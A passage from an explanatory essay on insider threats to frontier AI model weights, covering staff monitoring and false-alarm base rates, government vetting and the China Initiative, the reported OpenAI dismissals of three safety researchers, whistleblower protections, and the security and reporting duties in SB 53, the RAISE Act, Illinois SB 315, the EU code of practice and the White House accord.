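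Logs miss some warning signs, so many programmes require staff to report foreign travel, outside jobs and approaches from foreign officials. This gives honest employees a routine way to mention an odd approach, and other records may reveal what dishonest employees leave out. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google three times in one week. Comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed him.

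When someone resigns, the company should end their access quickly and check what they copied in their last few months. Verizon found that employers caught many breaches this way, which is some of the better evidence for any part of these programmes.

The last element is support for staff under pressure. An engineer whose relatives abroad receive threats is more likely to report them if she expects help instead of dismissal. The company could give her a confidential contact and a lawyer, and temporarily move her to work without access to the weights, at the same pay. This costs little, and it is the only part of the programme that could stop coercion before it leads to a theft.

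### Most alarms will be false

Governments have screened staff for decades, with mixed results. Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes and Edward Snowden all held security clearances, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. A clearance is therefore no guarantee that someone can be trusted, though these cases don't show how often screening fails, because nobody can count the spies it rejected or deterred. Private checks are usually much lighter than government ones, and KnowBe4's did not catch its North Korean recruit.

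Screening at hiring also can't detect a decision that someone has yet to make. Most of the recent spies in Herbig's study volunteered to spy. A person who volunteers after ten years in a job might have passed an honest and thorough check at the start.

Monitoring can catch people who change after they are vetted, but spies are rare, so even an accurate system mostly flags honest employees. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its monitoring flags 80% of the spies and 1% of the honest employees in a year. It would flag four spies and about 50 honest employees, so a flagged employee would have about a 7% chance of being a spy.

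| Group | Spies flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 employees | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| All 5,000, if a second check must agree | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Only the 50 people who can copy the weights | 0.04 | 0.5 | 7% |

These numbers are invented, and the real false-alarm rate is probably higher. At 1% a month instead of 1% a year, the company would have to investigate about 600 false alarms a year.

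A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's, although it also lets one more spy through on average. In practice, the errors are often correlated. For example, an engineer who visits family abroad will have unusual travel, login locations and working hours, all for the same innocent reason.

If the company monitors only the 50 people who can copy the weights, it gets about one alarm every two years and can investigate each one carefully and discreetly. This is a further reason to keep the access list short. However, each alarm is no more reliable than under wider monitoring if spies are as common among those 50 people as among everyone else.

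The US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie detectors in 2003. With ten spies among 10,000 employees, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 honest people. US law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors.

Monitoring is also difficult in practice because honest people often break rules. Most of the deliberate misuse in Verizon's data was for convenience, so an alarm can correctly detect a rule breach without exposing a spy. No AI developer appears to have published its false-alarm rate or the number of insiders it has caught, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these programmes work well.

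### What a company can't do alone

A company can check references and public records but can't search intelligence files. If an agency learns from an intercepted call that an engineer is meeting a foreign intelligence officer, it may refuse to tell his employer for fear of exposing the source. It may instead tell one executive with a clearance, who then can't explain to anyone else why the engineer has lost his access. Agencies do sometimes warn companies, as Western officials reportedly warned Twitter about Ali Alzabarah.

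Only governments can grant security clearances, and the US government grants them to people whose work involves classified information. A developer can obtain clearances for staff who work on classified contracts, but not for everyone who handles its models, because weights trained for commercial use are generally not classified.

An American employer also can't simply refuse to hire people from China or Saudi Arabia. Federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin. It also prohibits preferring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Export controls may require a company to get a licence before it shows certain technology to a foreign national, but they don't give it general permission to hire only Americans. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that the company had treated export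 controls as such permission and turned away refugees, but the department dropped the case in 2025.

### Government vetting and the China Initiative

The main argument for government vetting is that a government has the resources to match the attacker's. A company's security team can't be expected to recognise a recruit whom a foreign service has prepared for years, while a counterintelligence agency might already know of the officer who prepared him. Government vetting could also apply one standard across the industry, so a developer would not unknowingly hire someone whom a rival had dismissed as a suspected spy. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* for going much further, with clearances and strict vetting for researchers, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

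Requiring security clearances for a whole research staff would reduce the number of potential spies, but it would also seriously deplete the staff able to build the model. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, and they can take many months. Many researchers at American developers were born abroad, a large number of them in China. Some of those who couldn't get a clearance would go to universities, or to developers in other countries, including the countries that the requirement was meant to guard against.

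Nationality is a poor test of loyalty even where it carries some information. By the Cato Institute's figures, investigators identified foreign-born residents as spies at about six times the rate of native-born Americans. If one in 1,000 native-born engineers and six in 1,000 foreign-born engineers were spies, a ban on foreign-born engineers would turn away 994 honest people for every six spies, and it would not exclude native-born spies. The sixfold difference may also partly reflect where investigators look.

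The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage, is a well-known warning about how investigators choose whom to investigate. Its cases included real spies such as Xu Yanjun, who recruited employees of aviation companies. But the department also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications and other forms, without accusing them of stealing anything. A judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. Matthew Olsen, who then led the department's national security division, ended the programme. He said he had not found that bias drove its decisions, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for investigating and prosecuting people with ties to China.

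The initiative is a better argument against broad suspicion than against all government help. An agency can brief a developer on how foreign intelligence services recruit, warn it about a particular person, or vet the few dozen people who can copy the weights, whatever their nationality. Those steps would affect far fewer people than requiring clearances for everyone. Employees would still need a way to challenge mistakes, which is hard to provide if the evidence is secret.

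Government help also creates new insiders. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this access as voluntary and subject to conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk. The conditions are sensible, since Hanssen and Montes both spied while working for the government.

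### The OpenAI dismissals and whistleblowing

An employee who sends internal documents to an outsider may be a thief or a whistleblower, and monitoring software can't determine which. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). All three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers. The information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

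The three researchers give a different account. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

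OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not describe what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge the case. All three had posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was glad to be allowed to criticise his employer. The timing would fit either retaliation or an unrelated breach of the rules by people who happened to be outspoken. Nobody has suggested that model weights were involved.

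Developers have a legitimate reason to control what their staff tell outside safety groups. RAND warned that a recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner, and an employee used to informal exchanges with evaluators would be easier to fool. An approved channel to a known evaluator would reduce that risk without ending the exchanges.

The researchers said the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged staff from speaking freely. If they are right, security will suffer too, because an insider-threat programme depends on employees to report strange approaches, admit their own mistakes and point out weak controls. People who fear dismissal will do less of all three.

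Protecting weights need not conflict much with whistleblowing, because a whistleblower rarely needs the weights. Emails or test results are enough to show that a model is dangerous or that a company has misled the public. Egress limits and hardened interfaces barely affect someone sharing a ten-page document. The conflict arises mostly from monitoring messages and documents.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. This whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many safety researchers and the engineers who guard the weights. It does not cover contractors. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed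 to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection covers only reports an employee makes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so this part of the law probably would not protect someone who took a concern to METR alone. It could protect a security engineer who told the attorney general that the company was not following its own published rules for guarding weights, since breaking those rules is a breach of the law.

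### What the laws require

SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, applies most fully to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists this among the required disclosures.

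However, the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer must describe its practices and follow them, but it can redact details that would help an attacker. If it fails to comply with its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, less than half the value of the share grant Alfozan received when he joined OpenAI. A developer that promises more also takes on more legal risk, which may encourage vague promises.

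The duty to report thefts is weaker still, because a developer must tell the state about unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government quietly copied a model and used it for research, it would probably not cause an injury traceable to the theft. The developer could keep the theft secret without breaking this rule, although other laws or contracts might require it to disclose the theft.

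New York's RAISE Act has the same wording on weights and the same condition on reporting as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

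Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of the law's most distinctive features. According to Digital Policy Alert, the governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The details here come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed act may differ. Under the bill, large developers must publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report.

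Such audits could be the first regular outside check on developers' security claims. But an auditor would assess whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with modest aims could pass easily.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks signatories to set a security goal that covers both outside attackers and insiders. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity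 for these models whether or not their developers sign the code.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 adds little protection for model weights. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the controls as covering "unauthorised access to technical systems", but the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns models that hack other systems and does not mention weights or anyone stealing them. The accord also provides no common auditor or test.

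Trump's "super intelligence" accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump, but neither company signed. Both companies run data centres that other developers' models depend on, so some of the administrators closest to those models' weights work for companies outside the accord.

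| Measure | Status | Names insiders or outsiders? | Duty to report stolen weights | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Both | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Both | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (engrossed bill) | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Both | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | $1 million, then $3 million |
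| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Both | Within five days | None under the code; fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Neither | None | None |

Of these five measures, only the EU code calls for background checks. Under the three state laws, developers decide whom to vet, how closely to watch them and how to handle a suspect.
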